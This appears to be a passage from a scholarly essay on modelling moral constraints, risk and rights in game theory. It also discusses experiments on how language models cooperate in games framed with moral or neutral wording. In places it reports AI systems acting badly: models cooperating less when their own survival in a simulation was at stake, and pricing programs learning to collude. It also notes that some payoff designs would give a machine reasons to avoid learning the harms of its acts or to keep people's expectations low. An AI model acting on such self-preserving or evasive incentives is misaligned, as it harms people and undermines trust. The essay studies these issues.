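- *Dominance*: if the theory permits *x* and forbids *y* in one situation, it forbids *y* in every situation where *x* is available.

Constraints violate agent neutrality. Suppose you violate a right and I violate none in one world, and we swap roles in another. If each of us had to choose between these worlds, I ought to choose the first and you ought to choose the second. A defender of writing constraints into payoffs can rank worlds from each person's position. But Brown shows that many different rankings then fit the theory equally well, because comparing a world from my position with a world from yours never affects what either of us should do. So there is no single good that everyone ought to maximize.

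This is a serious objection to calling the theory consequentialist, but it does little to weaken the game-theoretic model. Game theorists treat comparisons between different players' payoffs as meaningless, and standard solution concepts don't require them. A machine can act on its own ranking whether or not that ranking describes a common good.

Moral dilemmas are a more practical problem. If a theory absolutely forbids violating rights and an agent can't avoid violating one, every option is wrong. But a finite list of payoffs always has a highest number, so a program that maximizes payoffs will classify some option as permissible. Brown argues that letting some outcomes be incomparable does not help, because a finite set will still contain at least one option that no other beats. A machine can still use the payoffs to choose an option in a dilemma, but the payoffs cannot represent that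 every option is wrong.

### A finite penalty

Suppose the agent's payoff is minus the number of deaths, with an extra penalty of *K* for each person she kills in the present choice. She can kill one person to save *n* others. Killing gives her −1 − *K* and refraining gives her −*n*, so she kills when *n* is greater than *K* + 1.

| Penalty *K* | Smallest *n* for which she kills |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
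| 10 | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,002 |

With *K* = 10, the surgeon in Transplant gets −11 for operating and −5 for holding back, so she holds back. When the runaway train threatens one person on each track, any positive *K* gives player 1 a higher payoff for leaving the switch alone. If a million and two lives depend on a single killing, even the largest penalty in the table is too small to prevent it. This matches the view that a constraint no longer applies when nothing else will avert a catastrophe.

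A large finite penalty does not match an absolute constraint, though AI researchers sometimes treat the two as the same. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) describes the deontological prohibition on torture as absolute and suggests representing it by a negative score about ten times as large as the one a consequentialist would give. A large enough benefit still outweighs a score of that size, so the score represents only a strong constraint. The same is true of any finite penalty in the reward that designers use to train an agent.

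Finite penalties do handle risk smoothly. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that if a certain violation gives a reason of weight *W* against an act, a probability *p* of a violation gives a reason of weight *p* × *W*. Suppose the penalty *K* for a killing is equivalent to a million deaths, and an ambulance driver has a one in ten million chance of killing a pedestrian. The expected loss is about a tenth of a death, so she should drive if she will save a patient. Huemer recommends this moderate position. Tarsney thinks that it gives up most of what made deontology distinctive and is less appealing than either utilitarianism or absolutism, because it sacrifices simplicity to fit doubtful intuitions.

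### An absolute penalty

To make the constraint absolute, a modeller could set *K* to infinity. No number of lives then justifies a killing, but even a one in ten million chance of killing somebody has an infinite expected loss, exactly as bad as certainty. The ambulance driver's expected payoff is the same whether she drives carefully to the hospital or aims at a pedestrian. If staying at home also carries some tiny chance of killing somebody, all her options tie. If fulfilling a duty has infinite positive value, as Tarsney says it does in Colyvan, Cox and Steele's model of absolute obligations, then an option that could bring either an infinite gain or an infinite loss has no defined expected value.

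A *lexical* penalty avoids the ties. The payoff becomes a pair of numbers, one for the constraint and one for everything else. The agent compares options by the first number and uses the second only to break ties, just as a dictionary uses second letters only to order words with the same first letter. This model ranks careful driving above aiming at a pedestrian, but it also ranks staying at home above careful driving if doing so lowers the risk of killing by one in a billion, however many patients are waiting. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) quotes Shelly Kagan's description of such an agent, who must stay "huddled in the corner, not daring to move".

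An agent with a lexical penalty violates *continuity*, one of the axioms from which von Neumann and Morgenstern derived numerical payoffs. Roughly, the axiom is that if *A* is better than *B*, and *B* is better than *C*, then a gamble between *A* and *C* is better than *B* once the chance of *C* is small enough. Let *A* be getting a patient to hospital, *B* staying at home, and *C* killing a pedestrian. The agent prefers *B* to every gamble with any chance of *C*. No single scale of ordinary numbers can represent these preferences, because on such a scale a small enough chance of a finite loss is worth taking for any given gain.

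Many people have the intuition that some catastrophes are so bad that no ordinary gain justifies any risk of them. But this intuition is hard to confine to catastrophes. Stefánsson's *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* considers someone who maximizes a continuous quantity, such as lifetime income, when outcomes are certain. Given transitivity and a weak principle about trade-offs, this person cannot accept continuity in easy cases and reject it in extreme ones. The result does not directly refute a lexical ban on killing, because someone who accepts the ban is not maximizing a single continuous quantity.

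### Thresholds of risk

An absolutist who wants to let the ambulance leave the garage can say that the constraint applies only when the probability of killing is high enough. Requiring certainty would make the constraint useless, since almost nothing is certain. So the absolutist needs a threshold *t* between 0 and 1.

A case from Smith and Jackson's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), which Tarsney restates, shows the problem. Two skiers are heading down different slopes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. Your moral theory tells you to shoot a skier who means to kill, but absolutely forbids shooting one who doesn't know of the danger. Suppose the threshold *t* is 10%, and each skier has an independent 9% chance of being innocent. Each shot is permitted on its own, but the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.91²,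 or about 17%, so you may not shoot both.

The same arithmetic applies to courts. Suppose judges may never take more than a 10% risk of punishing an innocent person, and they convict only when the chance of innocence is at most one in ten thousand. If every conviction carries that maximum risk, the chance of having punished at least one innocent person passes 10% at the 1,054th conviction. Huemer concludes that absolutism would forbid almost any criminal justice system in a large society.

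One repair applies the threshold to each potential victim separately, so a court may convict many people as long as no individual faces too high a risk. Huemer objects with the case of a soldier who can end a war in several ways. One is to shoot the enemy leader's brother, which carries a 10.1% chance of killing an innocent man. Another is to destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random by a computer. This will certainly kill a million innocent people, but each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk. A threshold of 10% therefore forbids the soldier to shoot the brother but allows him to destroy the city.

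Tarsney has a different defence, which also explains where a threshold might come from. Suppose I may have promised to help Petunia paint her house this afternoon, but I also have tickets to a game. If I made no promise, painting is worth 5 to me and the game 20. If I did promise, painting is worth plus infinity and the game minus infinity. Tarsney asks which option is more likely to reach each level of value, rather than multiplying the values by probabilities. If the chance that I promised is 50%, painting is certain to be worth at least 5, while the game has only a 50% chance of that. Both have a 50% chance of being worth at least 20, and only painting can be worth more. Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every level and more likely to reach some, so I should paint. At 49%, the game has the better chance of reaching 20, so the argument no longer applies.

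A threshold near 50% may suit a half-remembered promise, but it would let a judge sentence someone with a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney accepts that strict constraints may need further principles, and treats his result as a minimum. He replies to the skier case that a constraint applies to single choices, not separately to combinations of them. If you could shoot each skier separately, you may shoot both, even with one bullet, because you are still making two choices. But if the only possible shot would hit both skiers, you face one choice with a 17% risk, and under a 10% threshold you may not fire. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive. It also means, oddly, that a modeller could make the double shot permissible by adding a separate shot at each skier to the game, even if neither is used.

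### Barrington's model for absolutist AI

Ignoring small probabilities also makes the verdict depend on how the modeller divides up outcomes. In an example from Barrington's thesis, two commanders want to test identical missiles, each with a 0.4% chance of going astray. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 civilians. If Doris's does, it is equally likely to hit a building with 99 civilians or one with 101. If both commanders ignore outcomes less likely than 0.3%, Doris is permitted to fire but Boris is not, because each of her two possible disasters has a probability of 0.2%.

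*Absolutist AI* (Barrington 2023) proposes a model that keeps every probability and rounds the total instead. Each act has an expected *deontic weight*, which measures how far it is expected to violate duties, and an expected value, which measures how good its results are likely to be. The agent rounds the deontic weight to the nearest multiple of some number that depends on the context, picks the act with the best rounded weight, and breaks ties by expected value. Suppose that each killing weighs −1 and the agent rounds to the nearest tenth. A 1% chance of killing one person has a weight of −0.01, which rounds to zero, so a large enough benefit can justify it. A 1% chance of killing a hundred people has a weight of −1, which no benefit can justify if a safe alternative exists. Boris and Doris get the same answer because their expected weights are both −0.4.

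Barrington intends the model as a safeguard for AI systems whose goals may be wrong. He argues that if a system concludes that it should kill millions of people, a fault in the system is far more likely than a sound argument for the killing, so an absolute bar should improve its behaviour. He prefers a bar to teaching the system a convenient falsehood, such as that humans are worth more than any number of happier beings. A capable system may discover that the claim is false or draw harmful conclusions from it.

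Rounding lets an agent take a small enough chance of killing, so it removes the breach of continuity in the ambulance case. But Barrington's agent still breaks another axiom, *independence*. He calls his form of it the sure thing principle, by which if you ought to do something whether or not a certain fact holds, you ought to do it when you don't know whether it holds. Suppose Ronnie aims a revolver at Amber. One of its hundred chambers is loaded, and he doesn't know which. If the loaded chamber comes up, pulling the trigger kills Amber and not pulling it leads to many other deaths, say 200. If any other chamber comes up, pulling only frightens her. If Ronnie knew the chamber was loaded, he would have a duty not to pull. If he knew it was empty, he would have no reason to frighten her. But when he doesn't know, the 1% risk of killing her rounds to zero, and he ought to pull because not pulling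 leads to two deaths on average.

Barrington finds this plausible for an absolutist. Arguments for the standard axioms show that people who break them can end up with worse outcomes than they could have had, and an absolutist already accepts worse outcomes for the sake of duty. But if Ronnie could look into the chamber first, he would never pull the trigger, and the 200 would die whenever the chamber was loaded. By the model's own standard, he does better not to look. This is troubling for a machine, because a system built this way could have a reason to avoid finding out whether its acts will kill.

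The two skiers case is also a problem for the model. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once an agent has already taken some risk, which would stop the agent from splitting a certain killing into many small gambles. Huemer had already objected to this kind of answer because it makes the standard of proof in a trial depend on the jurors' past verdicts. A jury that had once convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty to convict in its next case, while a new jury would need only 95%.

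The fuller version in Barrington's thesis takes the constraint out of the payoffs. The agent discards every act whose expected duty value falls below a threshold, then maximizes expected value among the rest. If killing one person has a duty value of −10 million and the threshold is −1,000, an act may carry at most a one in ten thousand chance of killing one person. This resembles treating rights as limits on the actions open to a player. But in a game with several players, the chance that an act kills may depend on what the others do. For the two self-driving cars, whether pulling left risks a collision depends on what the other car is likely to do. The program therefore cannot discard the forbidden actions before solving the game, because it has to predict the other car's move to determine which actions are forbidden.

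### When other options change an option's value

All of these models assume that an option keeps its value when the other options change. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen argued that ordinary manners violate this assumption. A guest may take an apple when offered two apples or nothing, but take nothing when there is only one apple, so as to leave it for someone else. No fixed payoffs for "an apple" and "nothing" produce both choices. The options can also reveal something about the person offering them. A visitor who would accept an acquaintance's offer of tea may leave if the offer is tea or cocaine.

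Some moral theories have the same structure and violate Brown's dominance condition. One, proposed by Theodore Sider, lets people sacrifice their own welfare even when this does not maximize the total. An agent may choose either what is best for everyone or what is best for everyone except herself. Suppose she can give a benefit to both herself and a stranger, to the stranger alone, or to herself alone. She may benefit both or only the stranger, but not only herself. If she can no longer benefit both, she may either keep the benefit or give it to the stranger. Losing the option to benefit both makes it permissible to benefit only herself, even though she can benefit only the stranger in either case.

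Some moral changes that follow a new option have a different structure from this. In an example from Szabo and Modgil, a self-driving car in a tunnel can kill three pedestrians or swerve hard into the wall and kill its passenger, and people judge that it should swerve. If the tunnel is wide enough for the car to scrape along the wall instead, with some chance of injuring its passenger and seriously injuring one pedestrian, swerving hard becomes more than duty requires. A fixed ranking can reproduce these permissions by tying the two manoeuvres for first place, but it then cannot express the judgment that swerving hard is better, though not required.

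The usual way to represent the guest's choice in payoffs is to describe outcomes more fully, so that "taking the last apple" and "taking one of several" have different payoffs. A game tree contains the information needed, because it shows what else a player could have done at each point. But if every outcome includes its menu, no outcome appears in two menus, so some ranking will fit any pattern of choices. Brown adds that menu-relative value has the same defect as agent-relative value, since many rankings fit equally well. Describing outcomes this way also makes it unsafe to simplify a game by deleting an option that nobody would choose, because removing the second apple changes what the guest should do with the first.

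### Matching behaviour without the reason

Payoffs can therefore reproduce a moderate constraint well if they are relative to the agent and the moment of choice. They can reproduce an absolute constraint only if the modeller gives up a single numerical scale or rules out forbidden actions before maximizing. Colyvan, Cox and Steele similarly conclude in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions* that decision theory in general can accommodate plausible versions of non-consequentialist theories, but some less easily than others, so it may not be ethically neutral.

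A model may get the verdicts right but the reasons wrong. Brown compares consequentializing a theory to being hired to paint a red house blue and instead building a blue copy next door. He thinks consequentializers can avoid this charge only by defining "the good" as whatever one ought to maximize, so that the ranking records the verdicts without explaining them. Tarsney, following Colyvan and colleagues, takes the same view of infinite penalties, since a Kantian's reason for refusing to lie is not that lies contain an infinite quantity of something bad. Portmore disagrees in *Consequentializing Constraints*, arguing that an agent-relative ranking accounts for constraints more plausibly than the usual picture of fixed limits on the pursuit of the good.

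The difference matters because a designer can check the machine's verdicts in only a limited number of cases, and the reason for a constraint determines how it applies to other cases. Suppose the healthy patient in Transplant offers his organs, knowing that he will die. If the surgeon's reason not to operate was his claim against her, she has to ask whether he has now waived it. A penalty for each person the surgeon kills is the same whether or not the patient consents, unless the designer added an exception.

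## Experiments in which equal payoffs produce different moral choices

A designer who wants to add missing facts to a game has to know which facts matter. Experimenters can look for them by keeping the payoffs fixed and changing something else, such as the game's name or what a player must do to get the money. If people then choose differently, the game may lack a morally relevant fact that the designer should add. But people may instead be responding to something with no moral importance, and a machine that imitates them would then copy their mistake. The choices alone do not show which explanation is right.

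### Lying for money and choosing it directly

In an experiment that Uri Gneezy published in 2005, a sender knew how much money each of two options would pay her and a receiver. She told the receiver that one option would earn him more, and he chose between them without seeing the amounts. About 75 pairs played each version. Other participants played a *dictator game*, in which one player chose between the same two options and the other had no move.

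The first amount in each pair is the sender's or dictator's, and the second is the other player's.

| Option A | Option B | Lied in favour of B | Chose B directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 36% | 66% |
| $5, $15 | $6, $5 | 17% | 42% |
| $5, $15 | $15, $5 | 52% | 90% |

If both groups felt the same about the money, about 40% to 60% of the people who would have taken option B were unwilling to lie for it. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) review the experiment in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* and conclude that people dislike lying in itself. Payoffs that depend only on who gets how much cannot represent that aversion.

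Drawing the game as a tree would not help, because only the meaning of its words makes one message a lie, and a tree does not show what a move means. Anyone who thinks deception is wrong in itself should conclude that the game omits a relevant fact. A strict consequentialist could say instead that the senders were too scrupulous, since an anonymous lie in a laboratory does no harm beyond the lost money.

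### Payoffs that depend on beliefs

Some economists account for such choices by letting payoffs depend on what the players believe. John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced these *psychological games* in 1989. In a psychological game, unlike in an ordinary one, the same outcome can be worth more or less to a player depending on what she or someone else expected.

The best-known example is *guilt aversion*, a dislike of giving people less than they expected. In a theory that Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg published in 2007, a player's payoff is roughly

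own money − *g* × (what the other player expected − what the other player gets),

where *g* is her sensitivity to guilt, and the bracket counts as zero if the other player gets at least what he expected. She can't observe his expectation, so she relies on her own belief about it.

Suppose the numbers in Claudia and Laura's original table measure money, and Laura has already sent her goods. Claudia believes Laura gave her a probability *q* of keeping her promise, so Laura expected 2*q*. If Claudia keeps her promise, she gets 2 and feels no guilt. If she breaks it, Laura gets 0 and Claudia's payoff is 3 − 2*gq*. She therefore keeps it if *gq* is greater than ½. With *g* = 1, she keeps it if she thinks Laura considered her more likely than not to do so. Promising raises *q*, so traders who have made promises play a different game from strangers who haven't, even though the goods are the same.

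Guilt aversion also explains why someone who hates lying can bluff at poker with a clear conscience. The other players do not expect honesty, so a bluff does not disappoint them. A model that subtracts the same amount of utility for every lie does not explain this.

But on this theory an obligation lasts only as long as the expectation. If Claudia has broken so many promises that Laura no longer expects anything from her, *q* is close to zero and guilt gives Claudia almost no reason to keep the next one. People who believe that promises bind do not usually think that breaking many of them frees someone from keeping the rest. A machine with these payoffs would also have a reason to keep people's expectations of it low.

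### The name of the game

Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) had pairs of people play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, called the Wall Street Game for some pairs and the Community Game for others. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) reports 48 participants and a cooperation rate 34.6 percentage points higher under the Community name. People who predicted how the players would behave expected the name to matter far less than it did. Players' reputations did not predict whether they would cooperate.

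Later experiments have had mixed results. In 2012, Tore Ellingsen and colleagues found a difference of 18.5 points in cooperation between the Community Game and the Stock Market Game among 448 participants. A 2020 experiment with 204 people found a difference of 10.7 points. An experiment with 52 people found 8.9 points less cooperation under "Community" than under "Banker". Experiments that compared a named game with a neutral one mostly found no significant effect. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) found that people who moved in sequence contributed more when the game was called the Wall Street Game.

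Ellingsen's team also tested why the name matters. If "Community" made people want to cooperate, it should still have an effect when a player already knows what the other has done. The effect disappeared when the players moved in turn or when only one of them controlled her own action. The name therefore seems to work mainly by changing what each player expects the other to do. The 2020 leadership experiment supports this explanation, since its reversed effect vanished once the researchers controlled for the players' beliefs.

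The 2023 study suggests that beliefs are only part of the explanation. Its 188 participants played a *public goods game* in groups of four. Each had 20 points and could put any number of them into a fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. A contributor therefore got back only 0.4 of each point she put in. Over ten rounds people contributed more under "Community" than under "Wall Street", but the name made no clear difference in a single round. Participants' beliefs about others and their separately measured concern for others both predicted their contributions, and concern appeared to matter most under "Community".

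Insofar as the game's name affects choices by changing what players expect of each other, they are responding to something relevant. Someone whose promise is conditional, as Claudia's may be, needs evidence of what the other player will do, and a payoff table doesn't include that evidence.

### Labels that reverse what people think is right

Capraro and Rand (2018) designed a game for *Do the Right Thing* in which only one person moves, so expectations about another player's move cannot explain any effect found in it. That person chooses between an equal division, which gives her and two others 13 cents each, and an unequal one, which gives her 15 cents and the others 23 and 13. The unequal division is less fair but produces 12 cents more in total.

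The researchers described this choice in two ways. In the "give" version, everyone starts with 13 cents, and the chooser can "be nice" by moving to the unequal division. In the "equalize" version, the three people start with the unequal amounts, and the chooser can "be nice" by giving up 2 cents to restore equality. Among 498 Americans, 5.6% chose equality in the give version and 47.2% in the equalize version. In another experiment, with 263 people, 55.3% chose equality when it was labelled "more fair" and the unequal division "less fair", but only 22.9% did when equality was labelled "less generous" and the unequal division "more generous".

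The wording also changed people's moral judgments. Of those who read the equalize version, 76.8% said the equal division was morally right, while 86.4% of those who read the give version said the unequal one was. People who took whichever option was called nice also tended to give more in a dictator game. Capraro and Rand conclude that generous people want to do what seems right in the situation, rather than to pursue equality or the largest total as such.

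Tappin and Capraro (2018) argue in *Doing good vs. avoiding bad in prosocial choice* that the original experiments had serious confounds, though their refined test again found that wording changed choices. The unequal division earns the chooser 2 cents more than the equal one, so in the give version she gains by being nice. This may help explain why so few people chose equality in that version, but not why nearly half did in the equalize version.

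These results are better evidence that something irrelevant influenced people's choices than that the payoffs leave out a relevant fact. The same three people get the same money in both versions. The versions differ in who owns what at the start, but respect for ownership should have made equality less popular in the equalize version, where restoring it takes 10 cents from someone who already had them. More likely, people were unsure whether equality or the total mattered more and took the word "nice" as guidance, as Capraro and Rand intended.

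Adding an option can have a similar effect. John List (2007) gave dictators $10 and recipients $5, and let the dictators give the recipients up to $5. About 70% gave something, most often $2.50. When dictators could also take $1 from the recipient, giving nothing became the most common choice, though only 20% took the dollar. These dictators seem to have judged an act partly by its alternatives, as Sen's guest does with the last apple.

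To capture the effects of wording, game theorists have proposed *language-based games*, in which payoffs depend on how the players describe what happens. Capraro and Vanzo suggest in *The power of moral words* (2019) that people weigh how good the generous act sounds against how bad the selfish one sounds, and are generous if the difference outweighs the cost. This rule may predict people's choices well, but it would be risky to build into a machine, because a supplier could make a harsh contract more attractive to the machine by calling it fair.

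### Language models in moral settings

Researchers have run similar tests on language models. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) built MoralSim for *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*. It places a repeated prisoner's dilemma or public goods game in one of three business settings:

- Two partners have signed a contract to report and pool their earnings, and each can misreport.
- Two rival AI companies can gain users by training on data that violates people's privacy.
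- Two rival manufacturers can use a cheaper cleaning formula that harms the environment.

The researchers compared these settings with a neutral version of each game. Nine models played against opponents that always cooperated or always defected. In some runs, the simulation ended early if the model's payoff fell below a threshold. The table shows how often each model cooperated, or how much of its endowment it contributed, on average.

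| Model | Neutral version | Moral settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

The settings add facts that most people would consider relevant, such as a signed contract or harm to people outside the game. All nine models cooperated more when given these facts, so MoralSim mainly supports the view that the bare game omits relevant facts. Rewording the prompts changed the scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 by an average of only 1.8 percentage points in the two configurations the researchers checked.

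Other results fit a moral explanation less well. Most models scored highest in the contract setting, where misreporting hurts only the partner, and lowest in the privacy setting, where it hurts outsiders. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the models treated a partner better than a competitor. All nine models cooperated less when their survival was at risk. Whether that was wrong depends on what the early ending represents, since a company's collapse can put people out of work, while the end of a simulation harms nobody.

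### The same game in different units

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number leaves the players' preferences and best replies and the game's equilibria unchanged, so it should not affect what the players choose. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this with a prisoner's dilemma about a criminal interrogation. Two suspects each get a penalty of 2 if they cooperate with each other and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by each of ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000.

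Each model played ten rounds against a copy of itself, with prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese or Arabic. The full data set covers 12,000 pairs, and the main analysis covers 10,000 pairs from five models. Each prompt described the model as either cooperative or selfish. The last two columns of the table show the increase in cooperation, in percentage points, when the prompt described the model as cooperative rather than selfish.

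| Model | Cooperation, lowest to highest across factors | Effect of "cooperative", factors of 0.1 or less | Effect of "cooperative", larger factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% to 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% to 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% to 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 40% to 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% to 91% | −44 | −30 |

With the smallest penalties, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. Qwen and Grok did so with larger penalties too.

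A model with a moral reason to cooperate could change its choices as the penalties grow without making a mistake. Suppose it counts betraying its partner as equal to a fixed penalty of 5. At the original scale, defecting reduces its penalty by 2 or 4 in a round, so it cooperates. If the penalties are 1,000 times larger, defecting reduces its penalty by 2,000 or 4,000, so it defects. But Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated more at larger scales. The models also differed so much that six of the ten pairs of response curves were negatively correlated, and no single moral consideration would produce this pattern.

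This is the clearest case here of an irrelevant influence, but its cause is unknown. Han and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that models may represent decimals differently from whole numbers, or that developers' later training had an effect. Comparisons between languages are less reliable because the Chinese and Arabic prompts listed penalties but told the models to maximize a reward.

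### Why a cooperation rate is a poor measure of morality

MoralSim scores cooperation as the moral choice. Affonso (2026) measured cooperation more widely in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Between generations, the rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% with Gemini 3.

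A model's average cooperation rate depends heavily on its opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in 4.5% after its opponent had defected, so its average would be high among cooperators and low among defectors. The most capable models faced only fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination, while the cheaper ones also played one another. Cooperation rates also depend on the experimental set-up. Qwen3-235B-A22B never cooperated in MoralSim's neutral games, but in Han and colleagues' experiment it cooperated about 40% of the time even at the scale where it cooperated least.

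An average also does not show when a model stops cooperating. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games in each of the first nine rounds, but never in the tenth and last, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but says it may instead not have applied backward induction.

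The deeper problem is that cooperation is sometimes wrong. Suppose Claudia and Laura sell the same product and have agreed to keep their prices high. Their profits could match the original table exactly, with "performs" meaning keeping the price high and "breaks" meaning cutting it. Both sellers gain if they keep the agreement, but their customers, who have no move in the game, pay higher prices. The trader who breaks the agreement does the right thing. The table is therefore an unfaithful model of the two situations, and any score computed from it will be the same for honest trade and price fixing. The danger is practical, since Affonso cites experiments in which pricing programs learned to collude without being instructed to. Even in Han and colleagues' interrogation, a suspect who cooperates helps a possible accomplice get a lighter penalty.

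MoralSim reduces this problem by choosing settings in which cooperation is the better act, but doesn't eliminate it. In the privacy version of the prisoner's dilemma, the two companies also gain more users if both respect privacy than if both violate it. A model that acts to protect users and a model that acts to protect the companies' joint profits could therefore get the same score. A tester could distinguish them by pairing each setting with one that has the same payoffs but where cooperation harms outsiders, then checking whether the model cooperates only in the harmless setting.

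## Rights as permitted and forbidden actions in a game form

When two sellers agree to keep their prices high, nothing in their payoffs shows that the agreement is wrong. A law against price fixing forbids the agreement without changing those payoffs, however much the sellers would gain. A modeller can treat rights the same way, by dividing the actions in a game form into permitted and forbidden ones before adding anyone's preferences. Economists and philosophers developed this model in reply to an earlier one, in which a right is a power over how society ranks outcomes.

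### Sen's liberal paradox

The earlier model comes from *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), where Sen proposed a minimum condition for individual liberty. He held that a person has a right only if she is *decisive* over at least one pair of outcomes, such as two that differ only in a private matter like what she reads. Being decisive means that if she prefers one of the two, society must not choose the other while her preferred one is available.

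His best-known example concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. Prude would like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and thinks it would be a waste if nobody did.

| | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| **Best** | nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| **Middle** | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
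| **Worst** | Lewd reads it | nobody reads it |

Lewd is decisive between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, because what he reads is his own business. He prefers to read it, which rules out "nobody reads it". Prude is likewise decisive between reading it himself and nobody reading it. He prefers that nobody read it, which rules out "Prude reads it". That leaves only "Lewd reads it", which both men rank below "Prude reads it".

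The *Pareto condition* requires society to prefer one outcome to another whenever everyone does. In this example, it rules out the last remaining outcome. Sen proved more generally that no method of ranking outcomes can accept every possible combination of preferences, satisfy the Pareto condition, make two people decisive over one pair each, and always leave a best outcome. Sen thought the Pareto condition should give way.

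Others have proposed that rights should not protect meddlesome preferences, such as Prude's wish to keep the book from Lewd. Dowding and van Hees (2003) reply in *The Construction of Rights* that it is hard to say which preferences are meddlesome. Most people want those who love them to have views about their lives, and one could just as well call such preferences caring.

### Choosing a shirt

Robert Nozick suggested a different account of rights in 1974, and Peter Gärdenfors, Robert Sugden and others developed it. Economists most often discuss the version in *Individual Rights Revisited* (Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura, 1992). On this account, a right consists of actions that its holder may take and actions that others may not take against her. Pattanaik and Xu (2006) state this account for game trees in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*. Wherever a player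 moves, the modeller divides her available actions into permitted and forbidden ones. Preferences matter only when people decide how to use their rights.

Unlike a fixed penalty for killing, this account can represent consent. In Transplant, the healthy patient gets a move in which he agrees to the operation or refuses. Operating is forbidden if he refuses, but a modeller who thinks he can waive his claim marks it as permitted if he agrees.

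Gaertner and his co-authors used an example to show that Sen's condition conflicts with the ordinary idea of a right. Two people, Ravi and Tom, each own a white shirt and a blue one, and each has the right to choose which to wear. They dress at the same time. Ravi likes their shirts to match, and Tom likes them to differ.

| | Ravi's order | Tom's order |
|---|---|---|
| **Best** | both white | Ravi white, Tom blue |
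| **Second** | both blue | Ravi blue, Tom white |
| **Third** | Ravi white, Tom blue | both white |
| **Worst** | Ravi blue, Tom white | both blue |

Neither Ravi nor Tom knows anything about the other's preferences, so each picks the shirt whose worst result is less bad. Ravi could end up with his third choice at worst if he wears white, but with his last choice if he wears blue, so he wears white. Tom wears white for the same reason.

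Tom would have preferred to wear blue while Ravi wore white. That outcome was available and differs from the actual one only in Tom's shirt. If Tom is decisive over this pair of outcomes, society has chosen one that Sen's condition forbids. But Tom chose the white shirt himself and nobody interfered, so it is hard to see how anyone infringed his right to choose.

Suppose instead that both men are bold, and each picks the shirt that could give him the best result. Ravi still wears white, but Tom now wears blue. The outcome has changed, though their preferences and options have not. Sen's framework cannot account for this change, because in it preferences and available outcomes together settle what society may choose. Pattanaik and Xu therefore think the problem is the framework itself, which suits a planner choosing for everyone better than people choosing for themselves. This was hard to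 see in the book example because there was only one copy, and somebody had to decide who got it.

Sen's condition does work when only one person's choice is still open. If Ravi has already put on his white shirt and Tom knows it, Tom will get whichever of the two remaining outcomes he prefers.

The same preferences also produce a paradox that Allan Gibbard published in 1974, which does not need the Pareto condition. Suppose each man is decisive over every pair of outcomes that differ only in his own shirt. When the shirts match, Tom would rather have changed his own, and when they differ, Ravi would rather have changed his. So each of the four outcomes is ruled out by one man's right. Peleg (1998), in *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, notes that Gibbard's case is matching pennies, which has no equilibrium in fixed actions. On the game-form account, the lack of such an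 equilibrium does not threaten anyone's rights, because each man can still choose his own shirt, even though one of them will wish he had chosen differently whatever they wear.

### Rights as powers

A game form contains many details that have nothing to do with rights. McQuillin and Sugden (2009), in *The representation of alienable and inalienable rights*, give the example of two people bargaining over a price. Freedom of contract requires that no sale take place unless both agree, and that nobody stop a sale they both agree to. To write this as a game form, the modeller must specify every offer, counter-offer and message, although many procedures respect the same freedom.

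An *effectivity function* leaves these details out. For each person and each group, it lists the sets of outcomes that they can guarantee, whatever the others do. Ravi can guarantee that the outcome is one of the two in which he wears white by wearing white, and he can do the same with blue. Tom has the same power over his own shirt. Together they can guarantee any of the four outcomes.

If Tom sees Ravi's shirt before choosing his own, he gains the power to guarantee that the shirts match, by copying Ravi, or that they differ, by doing the opposite. He could guarantee neither when they dressed at the same time. Each man still chooses freely between his own two shirts, so a description of their rights that mentions only this freedom would miss Tom's advantage.

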